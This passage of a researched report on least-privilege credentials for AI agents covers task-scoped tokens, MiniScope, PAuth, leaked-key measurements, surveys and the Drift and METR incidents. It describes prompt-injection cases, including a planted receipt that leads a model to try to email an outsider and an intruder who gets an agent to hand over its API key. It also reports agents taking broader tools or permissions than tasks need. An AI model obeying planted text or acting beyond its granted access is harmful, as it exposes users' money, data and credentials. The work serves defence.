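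The gap between the two recall columns probably comes from wording. Tasks in the public dataset often read like a list of steps, each of which points to a tool. The researchers' own tasks leave more for the model to infer, as people's requests tend to do. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do much better. But the model judges each tool separately, so it can miss a tool that is useful only in combination with another.

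Asking the agent to limit itself has worked poorly so far. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 tasks and asked which files each task should be able to read, write or execute. According to the summary in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models withheld access that tasks needed and also granted access that the tasks didn't need. In another test, cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

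### Working from the agent's plan

MiniScope, the broker that calculates the narrowest OAuth scopes for a plan, avoids the hardest part of the prediction by starting from the calls listed in the agent's plan. Zhu and colleagues tested it on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, each with 32 to 247 methods.

The researchers gave language models the same plans, along with a table showing which scopes allow which calls, and asked for the smallest sufficient set of scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer 70% to 83% of the time, while two open models matched it 20% to 34% of the time. The leading models mostly erred by granting broader permissions than needed. For requests that spanned several applications, GPT-5's scopes allowed 12% more methods than necessary, and Gemini's allowed 49% more. MiniScope's calculation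 added 1% to 6% to the running time. Asking a model instead cost about six cents extra per request in the multi-application tests.

This is good evidence for using ordinary software once a plan exists, but it doesn't show that the plan was right, because MiniScope's own answer was the standard of correctness.

There may also be no single narrowest scope. Suppose one scope allows reading every supplier's invoices, and another allows reading and commenting on one supplier's. Either is enough to read invoice 4417, and neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses its cost formula to make such choices, without discussing whether the best answer is unique. In these cases, someone has to choose on grounds other than least privilege, such as which data is more sensitive.

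Zhu and colleagues also ran their calculation on products already in use and found that six connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but its permissions covered 50 methods, including ones that change and delete email, when 32 would have been enough. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope for changing and deleting files. Developers requested these excess permissions even though they knew exactly which tools they were offering and no attacker or ambiguous request was involved.

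To estimate the burden on users, the researchers simulated three months of Gmail requests. Between 18% and 60% of requests led to a confirmation prompt, depending on the simulated user's habits. A cautious user saw about a quarter as many prompts as they would with a system that asks about every method separately. Some of this reduction came from choosing "Always allow".

### Authorizing an exact operation

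Every system so far grants permission for kinds of operation, such as making transfers. A user who wants to pay Bob $100 has to let the agent make transfers, and injected text can then redirect the money or change the amount. Rich authorization requests can name Bob and the $100, but only if the amount is known when the issuer creates the token.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, built a system called PAuth for cases where it isn't. Their example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, if the balance is over $1,000. Nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance. PAuth authorizes the calculation instead:

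1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software then extracts the part that determines Chase's payment, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns an envelope, a signed record of the value, 1,200, and of the query that produced it.
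4. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, recalculates the amount and compares the request with its slice.

In simplified form, Chase's slice is:

```
balance = value signed by Citi for this user's card
require balance > 1000
allow transfer(from: user, to: Citi, amount: balance / 4)
```

If injected text makes the agent request $301, or send the $300 to someone called John, the request doesn't match and Chase asks the user about that exact payment. The agent can't invent a larger balance because it can't forge Citi's signature.

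#### What the PAuth test found

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, a set of 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. (Yan and colleagues' coding test, also called AuthBench, is unrelated.) All 100 tasks ran without an extra prompt. The researchers then made 634 altered calls that changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth blocked all of them by referring them to the user.

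The perfect score for legitimate tasks applies to versions the researchers had rewritten to include all the necessary details. In their original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a prompt. One of the other 29 was to invite a new colleague using details in a message from Bob. The rewritten version includes her name, email address and channels.

The 634 blocked calls are weaker evidence than 634 independent trials would be. Once a slice is correct, exact comparison will reject any changed value, so testing more altered payments would add little. The uncertain step is translating a task into a slice. Two of the authors checked the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors. If those tasks were a random sample of what people ask for, that result would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. Real requests are likely to be messier.

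#### The assumptions behind it

PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous. Sharma and colleagues reasonably treat ambiguity as a separate problem, since OAuth grants too much even for a clear request. For ambiguous tasks, they suggest that the agent look up missing details, add them to the task text with highlighting, and ask the user to sign the new version. If an intruder planted the email address in Bob's message, the agent would copy it into the task, and only the user could catch it before signing. Surapani and colleagues raise the related worry that a manipulated prompt could ask for broader access than the user meant.

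Each service's language model must also translate the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that mistakes are mostly safe, because PAuth refuses anything that no rule allows, and a wrong rule would help an attacker only if it happened to match the attacker's values. This is true of invented account numbers, but the argument is less convincing for conditions, because omitting one can allow a wrong payment without any coincidence. For example, if Chase's model left out the $1,000 minimum, Chase would approve a $100 payment on a $400 balance.

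Adoption would also be difficult. Each service has to run a language model on the task and sign the values the model returns. In the tests, running the model cost an average of between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task. Every service also sees the full text of the task, including parts that concern other services. An organisation can put a trusted proxy in front of an unmodified service, but the proxy then holds the OAuth tokens and becomes another broker to protect.

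### How the approaches compare

The tests of the four systems used different tasks and different ways of counting errors, so the figures below can't be used to rank the systems. They do show where the difficulty lies in each one.

| | Over-granting | Under-granting | User prompts | Changes to services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's classifier with role limits | Excess of about 0.5 points out of 31 per task | 23% of tasks | Not measured | None, but the company must issue credentials for each task |
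| El Helou and colleagues | 7% of approvals wrong for one-tool tasks, 19% for three-tool tasks | 78% of three-tool tasks | Not measured | The issuer must read the task, through a trusted proxy |
| MiniScope | None relative to the plan, but scopes are often broad | Depends on the agent's plan | 18% to 60% of simulated requests | None |
| PAuth | None in 634 altered calls | None of 100 rewritten tasks, 29 of 100 in original wording | One signature per task, and one prompt for each mismatch | Each service must translate tasks and sign results, or use a proxy |

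MiniScope is the easiest to adopt because it works with scopes that services already offer, but it can't distinguish a correct recipient from a wrong one. PAuth can, but it requires changes that many services would have little reason to make. Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should report false refusals, user burden and delay as well as blocked attacks, but few of these experiments report all of them.

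The effect of a refusal also depends on the agent. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict limits on network access, files and system privileges. The operating system enforced the limits without notifying the agents. The effect on success and cost varied by model, so an undershoot of 21% doesn't mean that exactly 21% of tasks fail. One agent may find a permitted route to the same result, while another may keep retrying the blocked one.

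### Tasks that nobody can scope in advance

The main objection to scoping permissions in advance is that an agent may discover what it needs only as it works, as when it finds the credit note while reading invoice 4417. Noyan gives a larger example, in which an engineer asks an agent to find out why a production system failed. At first the agent seems to need only the ticket, but the ticket points to some code, and the code suggests a fault that the agent can confirm only by running the code. A classifier can't predict these needs from the original request.

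A better classifier wouldn't solve this problem, since the information it needs is missing. None of the test sets above measures how often this happens, because each one fixes the required permissions or operations in advance.

Noyan replies that even open-ended tasks can do without some permissions. For example, an agent investigating a failure probably doesn't need to post messages in Slack. That's true, and removing such permissions is probably worth doing, but it limits the damage much less than you would expect from the 84.4% figure.

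#### Escalation

An agent can start with few permissions and request more, as it does under MiniScope. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes that permissions should be harder to get when the consequences are more serious, so that an agent could easily get permission to read another log file but not to delete a database.

Escalation fits the way people delegate work, and it leaves a record of why each permission was added. But an agent often requests more permissions just after reading text that may have been planted, and people who face many requests may approve them by reflex.

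*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that predicts a limit on permissions for the whole task before any text from the code repository reaches the model. Injected text then can't raise the limit, but the system has to predict it from the request alone. The main agent can later give sub-agents narrower permissions within that limit, once it knows more about the task. In an example from *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a model trained to write such permissions divided a land-boundary dispute among three sub-agents. It gave them much narrower permissions than an untrained model did, and the task still succeeded.

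#### Checking every call

A system can instead wait to decide until the agent tries to act, when the exact file or recipient is known. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorized. Many developers would therefore have to add this check themselves.

The check still needs a standard to compare the call with. If that standard is another model's reading of the user's request, the prediction problem returns in a smaller form. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that Anthropic's classifier for approving agents' actions let through 17% (about nine) of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had asked. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026)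 reports that the model checks permissions better when it also gets a clear statement of what the agent may do. So per-call checks work best with a list written in advance, even an incomplete one.

#### Permissions that outlast their use

Adding permissions as a task develops can also leave an agent with permissions it no longer needs, if nobody removes the old ones. Suppose a task has three steps, reading a record, changing a setting and sending a message, and each needs a different permission. A token with all three permissions carries two unneeded ones at every step, for a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the agent gains each permission when it first needs it and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission instead expires after its step, the total is zero.

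*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this count to 12 simulated workflows. The average was 26 when all of a task's permissions were granted at the start and 13 when permissions were added on demand. It was zero when permissions expired after each step, but only because the researchers' software already had the requirements for every step.

They also had a small language model, Qwen2 7B, carry out a simulated mail task in which a planted delivery receipt contained a request to send a second message to an outsider. The model tried to send that message in every run. It went out in all nine runs where the permission to send was still active, and in none of the three where the permission had expired after the legitimate message. The model completed the real task in every run. The experiment used one workflow and a weak model, so it can't establish how common the danger is, but it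 shows how a token scoped to a whole task can still allow an attack late in that task.

### From excess permissions to spread

None of these experiments measures how far an intruder could get. They count unneeded permissions or blocked calls on services that the agent already uses. Lateral movement depends on what the intruder finds after reaching a service. In Noyan's scoring, database access has a weight of 3 whether the database holds lunch menus or the passwords to 40 other systems. Removing 84.4% of the weight could stop a break-in from spreading, or make little difference if the remaining permission opens the database with the passwords. *CreepScope* does not cover stolen credentials or work passed between agents.

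Zhou and Zhang recommend that tests count the unauthorized effects an agent could still cause, as well as what it did. That would help, but the tests would also have to track credentials from one system to the next. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) analyses how permissions held by several agents in a company can combine across departments and systems. It analyses the permissions as written and doesn't observe an intruder using them. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 146 tasks that test whether an agent leaks credentials across a trust boundary, for example through a workspace that several agents share. The tests end at the leak and don't cover use of the credential elsewhere.

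*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) comes closest to measuring how intruders spread. In its experiments, an AI agent attacked simulated company networks. In one attack, the agent exploited no software flaws and used only default or reused credentials and ordinary administrative tools. When the researchers added an AI defender to one network, the attacker compromised 6 machines instead of 11, and the time it needed rose from about 4 hours to 12. The attacker still gained control of the domain, the system that manages the network's accounts. The defender had left factory passwords on two monitoring tools.

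That experiment changed the defender but not the design of the credentials. To test task-scoped tokens, researchers would need to run the same attacker against the same network several times, changing only the scope or lifetime of the tokens, and count the machines the attacker reached each time.

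## Measurements and surveys of credentials in use

Published counts so far mostly cover the practices that task-scoped tokens would replace, such as keys left in code, tool servers that accept fixed keys, unneeded permissions, and accounts shared by several agents. Many of these counts come from companies that sell products to fix these problems.

### Keys left in code and on websites

*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports the largest regular scan for credentials in code. GitGuardian, which sells software that finds such credentials, searches public commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the code-hosting site. It found 28.65 million new secrets in commits from 2025, 34% more than in 2024.

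That growth rate depends on the method. GitGuardian originally published a 2024 total of 23.8 million, which *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites, and the rise from that total is only about 21%. The company has since improved its filter for harmless strings that look like secrets and rerun it on data back to 2021, which apparently cut the 2024 total by about a tenth. *API Secrets* treats such figures as a vendor's measurement and not a census, because they depend on which secrets the software recognises and how it handles duplicates. Finding a key also doesn't show that it worked or that anyone misused it.

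GitGuardian's retests of secrets that it confirmed as working in 2022 are more useful. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. The report's headline, that 64% of secrets leaked in 2022 remain valid, is too broad, because the retest leaves out secrets that had already stopped working or that the company couldn't check. But owners are clearly slow to revoke the secrets that do work. About one in twelve of those still working in January 2025 stopped working over the next year, and at that rate half of the rest would still work in nearly eight years. A five-minute token leaked in the same commits would have expired within minutes.

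GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also found that 28% of the incidents it recorded began outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while trying to fix something.

In 2025, commits that developers wrote with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets about twice as often as the average. For much of the year, these commits were also about twice as long, which gave each one more chances to contain a key. By December, their leak rate had fallen to the rate for human-written commits.

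GitGuardian also examined secrets that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 machines, most of them automated build machines. It found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked when it analyzed them. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would have left several others.

That comes to 4.8 secrets per machine, of which 11%, or about 0.5, worked. In the earlier model of spread, this would be too few to keep a break-in growing. But the figure is probably too low, because a secret found on several machines counts only once and owners may have revoked some before the analysis. Some machines were also more dangerous than the average, since about 30% held more than ten secrets and 5% held more than 100.

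In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million popular websites for keys, using records of the pages as a browser loaded them in September 2025. Their software found about 2 million candidate keys for 14 services, but only 1,748 worked. Nearly all the others were strings, such as tracking numbers, that happened to look like GitHub tokens, so a raw count of matches can greatly overstate the number of working keys. The working keys had been public for 12 months on average.

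The researchers also found that the 119 working GitHub tokens gave write access to 9,720 repositories. One token gave access to 3,496 repositories and others to none. Another token gave administrator rights over a company's payment services and all the code that sets up its infrastructure. Dunagan and colleagues found the same uneven pattern among administrators' accounts in 2007.

Demir and colleagues then emailed the affected organisations and checked the keys every day. After 14 days, the number of exposed keys had fallen by 50%, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without revoking it, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. After 172 days, 44% of the keys had stopped working. Some deleted keys had reappeared, probably by accident.

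### How agent tool servers authenticate

Three studies have measured how Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers handle authentication. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), produced for Astrix, a company that sells security for service accounts and keys, examined the source code of open-source servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched the internet for live servers and contacted each one. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), by an independent researcher, tested a smaller set of live servers in more depth.

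| | Skverer | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Over 5,200 open-source servers | 7,973 live servers | 414 live servers |
| Published | October 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
| No credentials needed | 12% | 40.55% | Not separated |
| Fixed key or token | 53% | 29% | Not separated |
| OAuth | 8.5% | 30.45% | 8.2% |

The figures differ partly because they describe different connections. An MCP server may need a key for the service behind it, such as a database, and may also require a credential from the agent that calls it. Skverer seems to count mainly the keys that servers need, while Zhou and colleagues counted what a server demands from its callers. A server that requires OAuth from every agent can still keep a permanent database password.

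Padilla reports that 91.8% of the servers lacked OAuth, though some of these may still have authenticated clients with a fixed key. The sample may also overrepresent open servers, because servers that reject unknown clients are harder to test. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, so many were probably short-lived trials.

Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the servers that required no authentication, and most were tests or demonstrations. One exception was a server that a company had meant for internal use, where anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. The 40.55% figure measures how often people leave servers open, so it greatly overstates how often they expose valuable data.

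OAuth doesn't guarantee a narrow token or even a safe sign-in. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth from start to finish and found at least one flaw in every one. Those 119 were the servers that let the researchers register automatically and complete the test, so the others may be better.

According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), fixed keys are so common because many services that people want to connect to their agents don't support OAuth. Users have to supply an API key (a fixed password for a program) instead, often through a configuration file. Setup guides for popular servers make this worse by showing the key written directly in that file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 worked.

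Commercial products often allow long-lived keys too. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* found that three in four plugins for Microsoft's Security Copilot can use a long-lived API key. The figure counts plugins that accept such keys, and customers may choose a safer option.

### Excess permissions and unused identities

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reviewed the main Kubernetes platforms and found that in half of them, every node held credentials as powerful as an administrator's. On those platforms, an intruder who escaped from any container could take over the whole cluster. The vendors have since fixed this, though add-ons from other companies may reintroduce the problem.

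Gu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *EPScan*, searched such add-ons for permissions that are dangerous even if the intruder controls just one pod and hasn't escaped to its node. Their software compared what each program's code does with the permissions its configuration requests. It found exploitable excess permissions in 50 of 108 applications, and about 95% of its findings were correct.

In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) studied 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. The applications had 418.75 permissions on average and needed 1.55. The average is misleading because only 47.7% of the applications had any excess permissions. The large totals come mostly from wildcards, which grant every permission that matches a pattern. For example, `s3:*` grants a function all 106 actions on AWS's file storage, even if the function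 only needs to read one file.

In the same data, functions had about 96 times the permissions they needed when all of an application's functions shared one policy, and 3.6 times when each function had its own. In one task-management application, five functions shared a policy with six permissions, although each function needed only one. The function that lists tasks could therefore also delete them. Some of the difference between the two ratios probably reflects the developers, since those who write separate policies are likely to be more careful in general.

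Yeboah-Duako and Datta used software to infer the required permissions from source code, so they overestimated the excess permissions wherever the software missed a call. Their sample also consists of public projects built with a single framework, so a company's private systems could be better or worse.

Microsoft's *Understanding the threat landscape for Kubernetes and containerized assets* reported in April 2025 that 51% of workload identities had been inactive for the past year. The article is about attacks on containers and gives the figure in a single line, drawn from Microsoft's own data. The figure is evidence that unused identities are poorly managed, but not that intruders have exploited them. An unused identity is dangerous only if it still has permissions and an intruder can get a credential for it, and the figure doesn't measure either condition. Shorter-lived tokens wouldn't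 help much here, since the identity can still request new ones.

There is less data on actual theft. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers are using Kubernetes misconfigurations to move from containers into cloud accounts*, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 saw suspicious activity linked to possible theft of service account tokens in 22% of cloud environments in 2025. That figure covers suspected rather than confirmed thefts, and Palo Alto Networks sells tools for detecting such activity.

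### How soon strangers try a planted key

Since at least 2020, researchers have deliberately leaked working AWS keys and waited for someone to use them. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) describes this as a genre and lists many examples. The results depend heavily on where the key is leaked.

Attackers quickly find keys posted on GitHub. In Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, attackers took one minute to begin abusing a key with full access to AWS's rented servers. SANS Internet Storm Center describes a similar test in which the first attempts came within minutes, while keys in other places went untested for days. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* compared more places, including web servers, storage buckets and text-sharing sites. Strangers found keys in all of them, but especially quickly on GitHub and in the public registries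 for Python and JavaScript packages.

For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put a key in each of 75 private repositories, then made the repositories public for periods ranging from 60 seconds to 12 hours. Nobody found a key in the first six minutes. This is slower than in Comparitech's test, where it took one minute, perhaps because the watchers look for new commits and a change of visibility is harder to notice.

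CyberDesserts, a small security blog, placed decoy keys on a server that looked like exposed AI infrastructure (*Compromised in 90 seconds*, 2026). Over five days, six separate groups of attack software collected the keys and tried most of them on AWS within 90 seconds. That time is measured from when the software collected the key, not from when the key became public.

The table uses the earlier validity formula to estimate how often a token would still have worked at first use.

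| Where the key was | Time to first use | 5-minute token | 15-minute token | 1-hour token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (Comparitech) | 1 minute | 80% | 93% | 98% |
| Decoy AI server (CyberDesserts) | Mostly under 90 seconds after collection | Over 70% | Over 90% | Over 97% |
| Private repository made public (Codatus) | At least 6 minutes | 0% | At most 60% | At most 90% |
| Other public places (SANS Internet Storm Center) | Days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

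In most obscure places on the web, a one-hour token would expire before an attacker could use it, and a five-minute token would have expired before anyone noticed the newly public repositories. To reliably expire before the software that monitors GitHub finds it, a token would have to last less than a minute, which is much shorter than any that AWS or Kubernetes will issue.

#### What "86 seconds" measures

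Microsoft's *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs one intrusion from the records of the company's Kubernetes service. The 86 seconds run from when a malicious software package arrived in a pod running an AI model to when credentials left the cluster. This differs from what the figures in this table measure, because no one planted a key and the time doesn't include any later use of the stolen credentials.

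The incident is therefore evidence of how fast an intruder can steal credentials, not how long a stolen one stays useful. The malicious code requested a credential from the cloud's identity service, just as the legitimate program does. Expiry is a weak defence against code that can keep requesting credentials. Sharma and Sedai point out that the request looks the same in the logs whichever program makes it.

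#### What attracts the watchers

Planted keys mostly measure the behaviour of opportunists, whose software searches public sites for anything valuable. AWS keys are ideal targets because they have a recognisable format and give immediate access to computing power. A token that can only read invoice 4417 would probably attract nobody. An intruder who has chosen a particular company may instead spend days inside its network before using what they find.

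The first use of a key isn't always an attack. In the test that SANS Internet Storm Center describes, almost all the attempts to use the GitHub keys came from a single company, which may have been a security firm checking whether the keys worked.

These tests are hard to reconcile with the retests of old secrets. If strangers try new GitHub keys within minutes, then many owners of keys that leaked in 2022 have presumably left strangers with working access for four years. Perhaps the thieves did damage that nobody traced to the key, or perhaps most keys for less popular services aren't worth stealing. We can't tell from either kind of study, because neither tracks what people did with a real leaked key.

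### Surveys of how agents sign in

Articles about agent security often repeat that 43% of organisations use shared service accounts for their agents. The figure comes from Baron's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), which reports on the Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 online survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for agents and other software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

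The survey asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it takes an action:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

These figures add up to 174%, so many respondents must have given more than one answer. The 43% is the share of organisations where shared or generic accounts are among the methods in use. It isn't the share of agents that share an account, or of organisations that run all their agents on one. HackerNoob.tips, a security website, presents the figure as showing several agents sharing a single long-lived account, but this question didn't cover how long the credentials last.

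The figure is much lower for another question in the same survey, which asked how organisations usually determine an agent's access. Baron reports that only 11% of respondents said it comes from a shared or generic account. The most common answers were preset rules (25%) and the permissions of the person making the request (23%). The answers add up to just under 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose one. Shared accounts may therefore be common without being the main arrangement in most organisations.

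The survey has another problem. In Baron, 18% of respondents say that their organisation uses no AI agents, which leaves 82% that do. Yet Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent* reports that 85% use agents in production. Respondents may have understood the two questions differently. In any case, differences of a few percentage points in this survey mean very little.

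Other surveys give quite different figures for sharing. Strata, an identity company, found that 35% of respondents rely on shared service accounts for agents, 44% on fixed API keys and 43% on usernames and passwords. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of security chiefs, found that only 21% of organisations use shared credentials or broad service accounts to control agents' access. Okta's wording covers more arrangements than Baron's but produced half the figure, so the choice of respondents may affect the result as much as the wording does. *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) reports a much higher figure, but it deserves little weight because it is a second-hand summary of a survey.

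The surveys agree more closely on separate identities for agents. In Baron, 36% of respondents give agents their own identity, compared with 32% in the second-hand summary. These figures may be too high, since an organisation could choose that answer in Baron's survey even if only some of its agents had their own identity.

*AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Lateral Movement* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites a finding by the security vendor Token Security that 51% of external actions by chatbot agents use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. This figure is unrelated to Microsoft's 51%. The same research found that 65% of those agents had never been used, so the 51% may describe actions that people configured, many of which never ran, rather than calls that agents made. Token Security has an obvious interest in a high number, but the finding is plausible given how many MCP servers rely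 on fixed keys.

### Where measured and reported practice differ

The survey answers are more reassuring than the scans, though the two cover different groups. In Baron, only 9% of respondents say that their organisation rarely or never replaces its agents' credentials, while 37% say that it does so at least weekly or at every use. Another 33% don't know, and they are probably not replacing credentials every week. In GitGuardian's scans of customers who use its credential-management product, 60.4% of the problems flagged were secrets overdue for replacement. The share of all secrets that are overdue could be much lower.

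Respondents' answers about permissions also conflict. In Baron, 57% are at least moderately confident that their agents have clear identities and suitably limited access, yet 74% agree that agents often get more access than they need, so at least 31% gave both answers. Some may have been thinking of their own agents in the first answer and other people's in the second. Measurements of ordinary software support the view that agents get too much access, since nearly half of the Lambda applications and nearly half of the Kubernetes add-ons had excess permissions.

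The surveys and measurements differ most on revocation. In Baron, 64% of respondents are at least moderately confident that they could quickly cut off a misbehaving agent. When Demir and colleagues told organisations about working keys on their public websites, three-quarters of the keys still worked two weeks later. An email to a general address is easier to miss than an agent deleting files, and some owners may have judged their keys harmless. But several organisations replied or removed the key from the page but left it working, so at least some of the delay came after somebody had read the warning.

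## Thefts of long-lived tokens from 2025 and 2026

In four cases from 2025 and 2026, intruders used leaked long-lived credentials. The published accounts can be compared by where each credential was stored, how long it worked, what it gave access to, who shared it and how its owner revoked it. Investigators seldom say which change would have prevented the damage, so most judgements on that point are inferences.

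### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, a sales-software company. Customers grant it OAuth tokens to connect it to their own systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. Anyone who obtained Drift's tokens could therefore enter the systems of hundreds of companies.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the case, reports that an intruder used these tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. The intruder counted the records of each type in a customer's Salesforce system and then exported large volumes of them, including user lists and support cases. Google's investigators think the main aim was to collect more credentials, because the intruder searched the exports for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service.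 The intruder could therefore get the key to a system the company had never connected to Drift, if an employee had pasted that key into a support case.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. The intruder may have taken data from fewer than that.

The best available description of where the tokens were stored comes from a weaker source, the security vendor Adversa AI's guide *OWASP ASI03* (2026). According to the guide, they were in storage in Drift's AWS environment, which the intruder reached after getting into Salesloft's code repositories between March and June. The guide dates the theft of the tokens to August in one passage and to those earlier months in another. A 30-day limit on token lifetime would have made tokens copied in June useless by August, but it would probably have changed little if the intruder copied them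 in August.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. Google's account doesn't include the tokens' lifetimes. But The Hacker News reported that the intruder had also stolen refresh tokens. The intruder could keep exchanging these for new access tokens, so making access tokens expire in five minutes would have achieved almost nothing. Replacing the refresh token at every use would probably have helped more, because Drift was still running and its next request with an old token could have exposed the theft.

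The intruder also held tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google announced this on 28 August, after revoking those tokens too. The email tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not to others at the same company, while the Salesforce tokens gave access to far more. Fewer customers may have connected their email, which would explain part of the difference, but this is still a rare example of one intruder using broad and narrow tokens in the same fortnight.

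Narrower scope would probably have helped most here. A sales chat agent needs to look up and record contacts, but most customers had little reason to let it export support cases in bulk. Separate accounts wouldn't have helped much, because each customer had already issued its own tokens and the weakness was that one company stored them all.

Another plausible remedy is to restrict where tokens work. Google published 20 network addresses linked to the intruder, and 18 of them were exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, it would have refused requests from those addresses. An intruder inside Drift's AWS environment might have sent the requests from there instead, though with a greater chance of being discovered.

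### METR

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, lost a single key. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from AWS. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public web behind a Google sign-in, but a flaw in the AI-written app that ran the agents silently switched the sign-in off. For several days, anyone who found the site could talk to the agents.

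The server held an API key to METR's account for publicly available models. METR suspects that the intruder was searching newly registered websites for signs of AI agents, hoping to find such keys. The intruder asked an agent for its key and got it. Kasselman and colleagues want to prevent this kind of leak with their rule that a model must never have access to a credential.

Over the next three weeks the intruder used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. That is an average of roughly $29,000 a day, or $100 every five minutes. METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

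- Its staff were used to heavy usage and odd error messages, because they run large evaluations.
- Its dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the provider had turned away for exceeding usage limits.
- It wasn't paying for the credits, so no bill arrived, and there was no way at the time to set a spending limit on a key of this kind.

Once staff realised that the increase didn't come from an evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's server. They shut the server down, revoked all the researcher's access and replaced every credential they found on it.

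A short lifetime for the API key would have helped only if something had also removed the intruder from the server. A five-minute key would have been worth about $100 to someone who copied it once, but this intruder had also added a login key to the server and could have come back for each new API key.

A spending cap would have been much more useful. With a limit of $1,000 a day, three weeks of theft would have cost at most $21,000, and the researcher would probably have hit the limit and asked why. A cap is a form of narrow scope, since it restricts how much the key can do. Earlier detection would have helped about as much, since revoking the key after one day would have avoided about 95% of the loss. These are inferences, though METR blames the missing cap for part of the delay. It has since added spending alerts where providers allow them, shortened credential lifetimes and reduced some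 permissions, but it doesn't say which change would have stopped the theft.

METR doesn't say how many people or programs used the stolen key. With a separate key for each researcher, staff could have seen at once whose usage had jumped, as long as the provider reported usage by key.

METR keeps access to unreleased models and confidential information separate from access to public models. That worked well here, because this researcher had access only to public models. Calif, the security firm that METR hired, checked the findings, and METR concluded that the intruder had taken nothing beyond the one key, which the intruder used to get computing time.

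That kind of separation depends on people sorting data correctly, because a permission limited to non-sensitive results also exposes any sensitive ones stored with them by mistake. In May, while other attackers were probing METR's public systems, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but somebody had mistakenly included some sensitive ones. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had read the data.

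### Application secrets in public code

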